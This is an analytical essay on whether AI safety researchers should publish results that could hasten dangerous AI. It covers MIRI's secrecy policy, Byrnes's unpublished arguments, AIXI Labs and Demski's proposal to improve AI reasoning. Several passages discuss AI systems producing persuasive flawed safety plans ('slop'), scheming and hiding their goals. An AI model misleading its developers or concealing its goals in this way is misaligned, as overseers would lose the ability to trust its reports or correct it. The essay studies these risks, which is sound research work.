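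Byrnes wouldn't expect any of this to apply to the kind of AI he fears. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he cites his argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the long series of improvements in LLMs comes from their particular reliance on data and computing. Brain-like AGI wouldn't share that reliance, and people could keep looking for it with toy models even if large training runs were limited. The dispute about a pause is therefore mostly a dispute about whether LLMs will stall. Someone who is unsure about that should, like Byrnes, count a pause as somewhat useful in case they don't.

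A pause in AI progress could make the mathematician's theorem more dangerous to publish, because a company that can't train a larger model has more reason to risk money on an unfamiliar idea.

### An illustrative calculation

To decide whether to publish, she has to weigh the safety benefit of her theorem against the time it might cost. The net effect on the risk of catastrophe is

*p*(bG − *c* × hG) + (1 − *p*)(bS − *c* × hS)

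Here *p* is the chance that an idea is missing, *b* is the risk her theorem would remove by making AI safer, *h* is the expected number of months by which it would bring dangerous AI forward, and *c* is the risk added by each month lost. G marks the values of *b* and *h* if there is a gap, and S marks their values if present methods are sufficient. A positive total means that publishing makes the world safer.

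All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose *p* is 50%. If there is a gap, her theorem removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, because theory has more time to become useful. If there isn't, it removes 0.05. Each month lost adds 0.5 points. If present methods are sufficient, publishing brings dangerous AI forward by 0.02 months, or about 14 hours. If there is a gap, it brings it forward by six months, but only if her theorem supplies the missing idea. Call the chance of that *q*, so that hG is 6*q* months. If *q* is 10%, the total is

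0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.02) = +0.07

If *q* is 20%, it is

0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5 × 1.2) + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.02) = −0.08

So she should publish in one case and not in the other. The answer changes at a *q* of a little under 15%. For most theorems, *q* must be far lower than that, because few reach a product and very few products would supply the missing idea. If a result is like interval arithmetic and only adds a guarantee to something developers can already do, *q* is practically zero and she should publish under either forecast. Her own theorem is a harder case because it concerns the ability Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs lack.

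The calculation treats the benefit and the danger as separate, but they probably rise together. A theorem that describes how the future machine revises its concepts would help someone build the machine and help a safety researcher predict what it will do. If doubling *q* to 20% also doubled the benefit under a gap to 0.8 points, the total would be +0.12 instead of −0.08. Whether the benefit rises this way depends on the theorem, because some results would help an engineer make a machine learn faster but give a safety researcher almost no information about its goals.

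The small figure of 14 hours also matters. If present methods are sufficient, her theorem does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than three days. A speedup that large is unlikely if LLMs will become dangerous within a few years anyway. It is more plausible if Reed is right and the remaining progress is slow.

People also disagree about *c*. Some think it would be safer to discover the algorithms for AGI early, because the world's supply of chips keeps growing and a later discovery could spread faster and do more. Forethought similarly argues that a method that improves with scale might give a threefold saving if found today but a hundredfold saving if found later, when training runs are larger, so AI would improve more suddenly. On this view, a month's delay is worth less than it seems and could even be harmful.

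Byrnes answers that if a gaming PC is enough for AGI, the world already has more than enough chips, and waiting barely worsens the problem. He would probably choose a high value for *c*. He expects superintelligence to follow so soon after the first sign that the new approach works that safety researchers must do nearly all their work before that sign. The argument from chips is stronger if AGI needs thousands of cards, because many more groups would then gain the means to build it each year.

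### If someone else would find the idea

The calculation assumes that other people would take six months to find the missing idea without her. That may be about right if many people are close to it. Transformer reports that researchers are betting billions of dollars on alternatives to scaling, and Alexander assumes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that laboratories have proposals of their own waiting.

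More computing power can also make an idea easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With the computing power available by then, even a badly built transformer would beat the LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it. So if companies keep building larger models, hiding an idea of this kind won't delay it for long.

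But some ideas don't become more obvious with larger computers. Byrnes's idea should work on a small machine, so people could have tested it years ago, yet they still haven't found it. If the rest of the field would take three years to find it rather than six months, the calculation's answer changes at a *q* of only about 2.4%. A long wait therefore gives theorists more time to do useful work, but it also means more harm if one of them gives the idea away.

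Independent discovery reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the danger. If someone else would publish the same theorem in six months, publishing it now gives safety researchers only six extra months to use it. They gain more if the other discoverer is a company that would keep it secret.

Soares noted that the longer MIRI waits to release a result, the more likely someone else is to have found it, and the less time others will have to build on it. A theorem that is dangerous to publish in 2026 might be harmless by 2029 because it is already widely known, but it might also come too late to help.

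### If several ideas are missing

Suppose that AGI needs two more ideas, one about revising concepts and one about planning. Separate groups are looking for them and, on their own, would find the first in year 8 and the second in year 10. If a mathematician publishes the idea about concepts today, AGI still has to wait until year 10 for the idea about planning, so publishing it doesn't bring AGI any sooner. If she publishes the idea about planning instead, AGI could come in year 8, two years sooner. She can't tell from her own work which idea the other groups would find last.

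This assumes that the people looking for the idea about concepts don't start looking for the other idea when she publishes. If they do, they may find it before year 10. Her paper might also persuade more people that the whole approach is promising.

Nobody knows such dates in advance, but it is possible to work out an average. Suppose that people look for *k* ideas at the same time, and that each is equally likely to turn up at any moment and takes ten years on average. Supplying one of them then brings the date when all are available forward by

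10/*k* years

on average. That is five years if two ideas are missing, and two years if five are. So a person who believes that many separate ideas are missing should worry less about giving away any one of them.

Publishing is more dangerous if the ideas have to come in order, as Benson-Tilsen thinks many of them do. Suppose nobody can start looking for the idea about planning until they have the idea about concepts, and finding it then takes two years. AGI would again arrive in year 10 if nobody interfered, but if the mathematician published the idea about concepts today, AGI could arrive in year 2. In a sequence like this, finding the next idea sooner always brings AGI sooner, so Benson-Tilsen's version of the insight-gap view gives the mathematician more reason for caution about that idea, even though it puts AGI further away.

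### If AI systems search for ideas

If LLMs take over much of the work of AI research, as Abram Demski expects, they could find the missing idea soon after the mathematician does, whether or not she publishes. If they do nine-tenths of the search ten times as fast, the whole search goes 5.3 times as fast, and her theorem might bring AGI forward by a little over one month instead of six.

However, the same systems could read her paper. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post expected the missing algorithms to come from an automated process that tries millions of ideas and draws on all the published papers and code. Theorems rarely affect products, partly because few engineers read them and fewer see a use for them. An AI system could read every published theorem about learning, write a program based on each, and test them all. That would include theorems from papers that no engineer has used in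 ten years, such as *Logical Induction*.

In the calculation, faster search lowers the number of months at stake, while automated reading raises *q*. For the danger to stay the same, *q* would have to rise by a factor of 5.3, from 10% to 53%. That seems too much for most theorems, because going unread is only one of the obstacles to using them. For example, an AI that read about an algorithm still couldn't use it if it took longer than the age of the universe to run. Such a rise is more plausible for a theorem that already came with a fast algorithm and had only gone unnoticed.

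If Byrnes is right that LLMs will help the search no more than earlier research tools did, publishing remains about as dangerous as it was, and the mathematician should think mostly about her human readers.

### How much depends on the forecast

In this calculation, a gap makes her theorem eight times as useful for safety (0.4 rather than 0.05), but it also raises the expected loss of time from 14 hours to several weeks. As the chance of a gap goes from zero to 100%, the net benefit of publishing rises from 0.04 points to 0.1 if *q* is 10%, but falls from 0.04 to −0.2 if *q* is 20%. If *q* is 12%, the net benefit stays at 0.04 whatever the forecast.

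Suppose one of her colleagues gives a 30% chance that an idea is missing and another gives 90%. Both should tell her to publish if they agree that *q* is 10%, and not to publish if they agree that it is 20%. Their disagreement would change her decision only if they also disagreed about the theorem itself, or if one of them thought a missing idea very unlikely. When *q* is 20%, publishing is the better choice only if the chance of a missing idea is below about 17%.

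## Secrecy, open publication and deliberate work on AI reasoning

Nobody can calculate *q* for a real theorem, so researchers who might have a dangerous result usually follow a general policy. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private. AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation, publishes openly. Abram Demski has suggested that safety researchers should deliberately improve AI's reasoning, even if this also makes AI more capable. The wisest choice depends largely on whether building dangerous AI still requires a new idea, and on what that idea is.

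### MIRI's private research

When MIRI adopted its policy, its research went beyond theorems. The year before, it had begun looking for a replacement for gradient descent, the usual training method, because gradient descent produces neural networks that nobody understands well. MIRI wanted a method that would work on just as wide a range of problems but produce systems that people could understand and aim at a chosen goal. Its staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas.

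Nate Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion". One of his examples is infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. In 1700 the best mathematicians were just as confused, but their successors found concepts that made sense of such questions, and an ordinary student can now learn them. Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about words like "optimisation" and would need clearer concepts to aim a very powerful machine.

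He didn't expect MIRI's methods to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost. But a general training method is closer to a product than logical induction is, because an engineer could try it on other problems as soon as it worked. So MIRI had a better case for secrecy here than with most of its theory. Under the policy, a result stays inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decides to release it, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit.

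MIRI had another reason for secrecy besides the danger of helping capability researchers. Soares says that he and his colleagues had been shying away from new ideas because an insight about alignment might turn out, five or ten years later, to have helped someone build more capable AI. Checking for this takes a lot of thought, and until they had done it, they tended to avoid having the idea at all. He feared that they were avoiding most of the deep ideas they were looking for. When MIRI held retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything outside the group, researchers said they could think more freely.

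Secrecy also saves the time spent explaining and defending half-finished work to strangers. Soares points out that start-up founders often like to work in private for this reason, and that early researchers in a science were often solitary or isolated.

The evidence for these benefits is mostly the researchers' own impressions, and a discussion that feels freer doesn't always lead to better results. The benefits come mainly from privacy early in the work. A mathematician could get them by telling nobody about her theorem for a year and then publishing it. Only the argument from danger supports keeping a finished result private permanently.

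Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were. Researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have built on, and MIRI would lose their criticism. Donors would see less of the work they were paying for, and secrecy would cause social awkwardness and extra administration. Soares planned to offset some of the hiring difficulty, and he wasn't very worried about what outsiders would lose. He expected the other drawbacks to remain in full, but he still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

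### What became of it

In its review of 2018, MIRI said its progress on the new methods was steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because software takes a long time to write. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on agent foundations, had predicted how much progress the year's published theory would show in each of five areas, and it fell short in three. But MIRI kept a larger share of its work private than he had expected, so it may have made some of the missing progress without publishing it.

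In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project.

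By early 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Those staff now found it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was AGI in nine years.

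This move towards the few-insights view weakened one of Soares's reasons for secrecy, since he had worried less about helping capability researchers if AGI was close. It also made MIRI dependent on persuading the public, which it had set aside in 2018 to concentrate on research.

The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. Most attempts to replace a successful technology fail, and nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. Some of the drawbacks of secrecy also turned out to be small. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, more than in 2018, although they could see little of its work.

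The loss of outside criticism may have mattered more, because if the theory was wrong, someone outside MIRI might have noticed in 2018. MIRI's public work from that year suggests how outsiders can help. One of the two areas that did as well as Garrabrant had predicted was conflicts between an AI's own parts. Most of the progress there came from a paper about systems that develop goals of their own during training, and three of its five authors worked outside MIRI.

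Secrecy also had a drawback that Soares didn't list. MIRI has described the failed project only in general terms, so another group could spend three years on the same approach without knowing why MIRI gave it up. Publishing a failed approach is usually safe, but Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a method that almost works might be useful to a capability researcher who could finish it.

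### An argument that outsiders can't check

Steven Byrnes expects that LLMs will not reach AGI, but he keeps his argument private. He has said that correct ideas about what LLMs lack could help someone supply it. In *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, an exchange with a reader, he gives two further reasons. If capability researchers are working on the wrong kind of AI, he doesn't want to talk them out of it. He would also feel bad about drawing safety researchers away from LLMs, because very few people are preparing for the danger they pose and he isn't that confident in his forecast.

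People who want to use Byrnes's forecast to plan their research can't examine his whole argument or judge him by past forecasts. He called his record in forecasting AI basically nonexistent in the comments on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. A critic of *Foom & Doom 1* found its case for a sudden breakthrough unconvincing, but accepted that Byrnes might have better arguments that were too dangerous to share. The critic had no way to tell whether any such arguments were strong or whether Byrnes sincerely but wrongly believed they were.

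Like Byrnes, two people who commented on his 2023 post had opinions about what LLMs lacked but preferred not to give the details in public. If sceptics often keep their best arguments to themselves, the insight-gap view will look weaker in public than it is. But any mistakes in those arguments will also last longer, because nobody else can find them.

For this reason I suspect Byrnes's secrecy does some harm if his private ideas are wrong. He has spent years preparing for a kind of AI that may not come, and a good critic might have persuaded him to spend some of that time differently. He accepts that spreading his ideas would have benefits, but he thinks the harms would mostly be greater. That judgement depends on his forecast, because someone who thinks LLMs will probably become dangerous without a new idea would see much less harm in publishing the argument and just as much benefit in having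 people check it.

Byrnes did publish part of his case in 2026, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. An LLM trained by imitation learns to continue a text as a person would. But to predict what a person would write after studying a new subject for months, a model would have to work out everything she had learned, which means running some learning algorithm itself. Byrnes thinks an LLM can't acquire this ability by imitation, however much text its prompt can hold. A developer could write a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, but then the program would be doing the learning. Byrnes left open whether such a program could work well.

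Once this was public, readers could argue with it. One reader, who had often argued that LLMs can't get by on what they learn from a prompt, now thought that this belief had led to worse predictions overall. They leaned towards expecting that small changes would be enough, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes could get some similar criticism of his private ideas by showing them to a few people who disagree with him and letting those people say publicly how convincing the ideas are.

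### AIXI Labs and open publication

AIXI Labs studies AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, and hopes to apply the results to agents based on LLMs. It wants to convince leading scientists that people could lose control of very powerful AI by developing a theory that explains current systems and predicts this danger. It also wants to develop safeguards, starting from Michael Cohen's proofs about cautious versions of AIXI.

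AIXI Labs has to publish its proofs if it wants to convince scientists. But it says it is more open than MIRI was mainly because it thinks AGI will probably arrive before its research has had time to speed up capabilities. Soares considered this possibility in 2018 and refused to rely on it.

AIXI Labs' reason for publishing relies on AGI arriving soon, even though the lab calls its own forecasts highly uncertain. It also thinks its safeguards could plausibly succeed only if AGI takes slightly longer and alignment is easy. A longer wait would therefore help its safety research but weaken its reason for publishing, because capability researchers would also have longer to use its papers. One of its researchers has become more convinced that AGI is close, partly because his earlier beliefs about the limits of LLMs led to poor predictions.

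When AIXI Labs announced its plans, a reader asked what it would do if it discovered something that made AIXI-like agents more capable. The reader thought such agents would be sociopathic by design, since they care only about reward. A researcher from AIXI Labs replied that all useful alignment research raises this concern to some degree.

That reply goes too far. No useful result is certain to be harmless, but some carry much less risk than others. Interval arithmetic, for example, is useful and doesn't speed up AI. The mathematician with the theorem about revising concepts still has to ask whether her result is more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

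The researcher also argued that engineers usually build a capability before theorists can explain it, and that safety now needs more explanation. This is a good reason to publish a theory of how LLMs learn from their prompts, since LLMs already have that ability, but it doesn't apply to an ability that AI still lacks. If the insight-gap view is right, engineers have not found the most important idea by trial and error, and a theorist could find it first.

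AIXI Labs studies AIXI to find safety methods for LLM agents, and says it won't try to build approximations of AIXI. It also won't encourage developers to use reinforcement learning to make LLMs more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. But other people can read its papers and use them as they like. According to the researcher, a start-up called Q Labs, which is older than AIXI Labs, already wants to create AIXI.

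Another commenter doubted that advanced AI will resemble AIXI. AIXI maximises reward, while developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want and change the training when the signal fails. If the commenter is right, companies will have less use for AIXI Labs' theorems, so publishing them is less dangerous. But the theorems will also be less useful for understanding the systems that companies build.

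### Demski's case for better reasoning

Demski begins *Anti-Slop Interventions?* with an argument by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe through "slop" than through scheming. Slop is work that looks good at first but is wrong. Suppose a company has an AI that can speed up research but is not yet powerful enough to be dangerous. The company asks it how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw. Nobody can test the plan on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company believes the plan, builds more powerful systems, and finds the flaw too late. This could happen even if the first AI had no bad intentions.

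An example with invented numbers shows why persuasive mistakes are so dangerous. Suppose an AI offers a company 100 plans, of which five would work. The company's experts accept all five, but they also accept a tenth of the flawed plans, or about ten, so an accepted plan has about a one-in-three chance of working. If a newer AI offers the same mix but argues so well that the experts accept half of the flawed plans, the chance falls to about one in ten. If this newer AI instead holds back 80 of the flawed plans because it is unsure about them, the experts accept seven or eight of the other 15 flawed plans, and the chance rises to 40%.

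Demski wants AI reasoning to be "coherent" in a broad sense. A model that reasons well about ethics when asked about it should use the same judgement when it writes software. If it knows something in one context, it should use that knowledge wherever it matters. It should prefer a valid argument that doesn't reach the answer to an invalid one that does, and it should know the limits of its knowledge.

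In early 2025, Demski thought that developers wouldn't achieve this by scaling up existing methods, and he considered reasoning models a move in the wrong direction. He suggested borrowing from logical induction, which, unlike those models, comes with proofs about how it reasons. He thought it plausible that its ideas could improve AI's reasoning and that safety researchers should try to use them this way. He suggested this even though some people he knew had long feared that capability researchers would borrow from logical induction.

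Demski illustrates the choice with an imaginary version of belief propagation that works for LLMs. A model using it would apply its knowledge in almost every relevant context. For example, if it could tell you that lye corrodes aluminium, it wouldn't advise you to store lye in an aluminium tank. If the inventor keeps the method secret, then two years later GPT-7 designs safety measures that are extremely convincing but inadequate. They become the standard, and humanity soon goes extinct. If the inventor publishes instead, companies adopt the method and GPT-7 judges its own safety proposals realistically. AI then develops faster but more safely. Demski admits that the story assumes an unrealistically good idea.

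A colleague argued that researchers should publish almost nothing, because future AIs will read what they publish and may not be aligned. Demski replied that people already use LLMs to help build the next LLMs, and that somebody will eventually make a serious mistake doing so. He compared safety researchers to people who can't leave a large group crossing unfamiliar country. They shouldn't say where the cliff is if most of the group wants to jump off it, but most other information about the route is worth sharing.

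### One day for one day

Byrnes objected that Demski might be speeding up AI's helpful and dangerous abilities by the same amount. If an idea makes AI useful for safety research one day sooner but also dangerous one day sooner, safety researchers gain nothing. He pointed out that they could also get better tools by hibernating for six months, which obviously wouldn't help.

Another commenter had in mind an idea that speeds up helpful abilities by three days and dangerous ones by only one. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people do one unit of safety research a day until useful AI arrives on day *H*, and *m* units a day from then until dangerous AI arrives on day *D*. By then they have done

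*H* + *m*(*D* − *H*)

units. If an idea brings useful AI forward by *a* days and dangerous AI forward by *b* days, the total changes by

*m*(*a* − *b*) − *a*

At a rate of one day for one day, researchers lose one unit, however useful the AI is. At three days for one, the change is 2*m* − 3, so they gain if AI makes them more than 1.5 times as fast.

Byrnes thinks the exchange is one day for one day. In his view, the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is that AI can't yet form a correct and coherent understanding of any complicated subject. Demski wants to improve roughly that ability, and so would be supplying the missing idea. Byrnes accepts that safety researchers can help themselves without supplying it, and he mentions a tool on the forum LessWrong that explains jargon.

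He also argues that it makes no difference when this ability arrives. Superintelligence will need it sooner or later, and he expects the time from coherent AI to superintelligence to be about the same whether coherent AI arrives tomorrow or in 20 years. He concludes that safety researchers might as well work on something else and leave this problem to capability researchers.

This would be wrong if something else were also holding superintelligence back. For example, if superintelligence needed far more chips than the world has now, coherent AI invented today could help safety researchers for years before anyone could build a superintelligence. Byrnes rejected this possibility because he thinks the world already has more than enough chips. Someone who disagrees with him about hardware should find Demski's proposal more attractive.

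### Whether AI can be dangerous while it produces slop

Byrnes sees little difference between an AI that produces slop and one that isn't very capable. He asked why an AI whose ideas about safety sound good but don't work would have any better ideas for improving itself.

Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether a change makes an AI better at its present tasks, so it can throw away 99 useless suggestions and keep the one that works. But it can't quickly test what that change will do over several years or in a much more powerful system. An AI could therefore be good at improving itself in the short term and still mislead people about the consequences. Demski once watched a programmer call a new AI tool magical after trying it on a few simple examples, then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. He expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for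 months or years, before they notice what is wrong.

Demski also thinks it is too simple to put capabilities and safety on one scale, as the "one day for one day" objection does. He pictures AI's abilities as a landscape, with easy tasks in the middle and harder ones further out. With present methods this landscape has cliffs, because a model may do very well on one kind of task and fail completely on a slightly different one. People test the model on tasks they can check and assume it is equally good at the rest. If a model extrapolated better, its performance would fall off gradually, and people would be more likely to notice its limits in time. He accepts that such a model would also be more capable.

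I think Demski is right that AI can be very capable and still produce slop. In 2026, models proved difficult theorems when a computer checked every step, but mathematicians still caught them overstating results that hadn't been checked this way. Much capability research can also be checked quickly, so AI could speed it up before anyone could trust its judgement about safety. But this doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because an idea that stopped AI from producing slop might still lead to dangerous AI sooner.

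If Byrnes is right that present methods can't produce dangerous AI without coherent reasoning, publishing a way to achieve that reasoning could be a terrible mistake. But if present methods can produce dangerous AI without it, such AI will arrive soon anyway, and safety researchers have more to gain from making AI reliable. So the proposal fits one form of the few-insights view, in which ordinary improvements make AI dangerous before they make it trustworthy.

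Another reader worried that better reasoning would help everyone reach dangerous AI sooner. Demski compared the AI companies to a teenager who runs around near cliffs, and better reasoning to magic shoes that make him faster but also improve his reactions, eyesight and even wisdom. Demski would give the teenager the shoes if he cared more about whether the teenager grows up than about how long the teenager stays one. He thinks you should withhold them only if the teenager has no chance of surviving either way.

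### Whether companies would listen

Byrnes also doubts that slop would be the reason companies build superintelligence before they know how to align it. He expects aligning a superintelligence to be harder than building one, because builders can use trial and error, while mistakes in alignment would be fatal. Companies will therefore probably be able to build one before they can align it. Their AI might fail to solve alignment by giving a convincing wrong answer, by scheming, or by honestly saying that it doesn't know, and he thinks people will go ahead and build superintelligence in all three cases. He says Yann LeCun, for example, already mistakenly believes he has solved the problem, without a persuasive AI having convinced him.

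Demski called this a significant point. He agreed that his proposal depends partly on the claim that it is much better for an early, powerful AI to say "I don't know" than to produce convincing slop. He said that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to continue, sharing almost any insight that could advance AI capabilities is a bad idea.

This is a demanding condition. In the example with 100 plans, the AI that held back its doubtful ones left the company with fewer to choose from. On a harder problem it might have none to offer, and a company with a rival close behind would have a strong reason to continue anyway. Some companies would probably stop, because their employees don't want to die. But Demski's proposal would look much safer if the leading companies first committed to stopping when their best model couldn't find a sound way to make the next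 one safe.

One commenter imagined an early AI going further than "I don't know" and telling its developers that it couldn't solve alignment, that they should stop scaling, and that it would rather spend some years working on the problem with very good human researchers. The commenter thought this unlikely with current AI. Demski added the condition that a method for improving AI's reasoning must not make scheming much more likely. His argument assumes that scheming isn't the main danger in the near future. If it is, better reasoning might just make an AI better at hiding its goals.

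### Telling a few people, or telling them later

Researchers who don't want to publish an idea can still share it with selected groups or wait to share it. Soares wanted MIRI to be able to choose which groups would see each result, such as other private safety teams or people with a strong commitment to security. A commenter on Demski's post suggested keeping ideas among a few trusted people until the leading companies start a serious joint effort at alignment. By then, the companies might have only two to eight months before competition forces them to continue. The researchers could then take their ideas to the companies, which the commenter expected could keep the ideas secret for a few months to a year.

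Demski thought this plan was doomed because training runs would be even more expensive by then and outsiders would find it harder to do anything significant. In his story, if the inventor tries to publish after GPT-7's safety measures have become standard, nobody notices. He thought that if researchers would eventually need the companies to listen to them, they should start early.

The commenter replied that researchers could get a company's attention by using a small model to show that their method made training more than ten times as efficient. That would probably work, but if such a method leaked, dangerous AI could arrive much sooner. The ideas that are easiest to introduce late are therefore also among the most dangerous to share early. A method that only makes a model more honest about its limits would be safer to share, but it would be harder to interest companies in it at the last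 minute.

### Whether better models have made the proposal unnecessary

AI reasoning has improved a great deal since Demski's proposal. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics at the first attempt. Computers have verified many later proofs. Companies made this progress with reasoning models, which Demski had called a move in the wrong direction, and as far as anyone knows they used nothing from logical induction.

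This weakens his case for proofs and programs. Safety researchers who waited, as Byrnes advised, now have much better help with mathematics and didn't risk speeding anything up themselves. The improvement also counts against Demski's belief that scaling up existing methods wouldn't be enough, at least where a computer can check the result.

But a computer can't check a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about unsolved conjectures suggests that models' confidence is still a poor guide to what they can do. Quanta Magazine calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled". This uncertainty matters to Demski because he wants a model to reach its answers for good reasons, and a correct answer doesn't prove that it did.

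In a discussion of how to make LLMs better at monitoring their own thinking, one person expected much less slop in programming but only slightly less in conversation, because slop often pleases the people who rate conversations. Another agreed that the problem would remain, but pointed out that companies increasingly sell AI to do people's work, where correct answers are worth more than flattery. Employers can discover that a program doesn't run or a customer has left. Nobody can check claims about a superintelligence that way until one exists, so commercial pressure will probably help least with Demski's main questions.

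The proposal is therefore more convincing now if safety researchers apply it narrowly. They have little reason to help companies improve reasoning in general, because companies are already doing that quickly. They have more reason to study whether a model can recognise when it doesn't know an answer that people can't check. This work could also help capabilities, but companies have less to gain from it than from better general reasoning.

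Demski's research on trust, which uses logical induction, goes partly in this direction. He has said he wants to know when one agent can justifiably trust another, in the sense that the first doesn't want to change how the second makes decisions. If he finds conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI in this sense, developers will have a precise target for alignment. They could use it to judge an AI's advice about safety even if his theorem didn't improve the advice.
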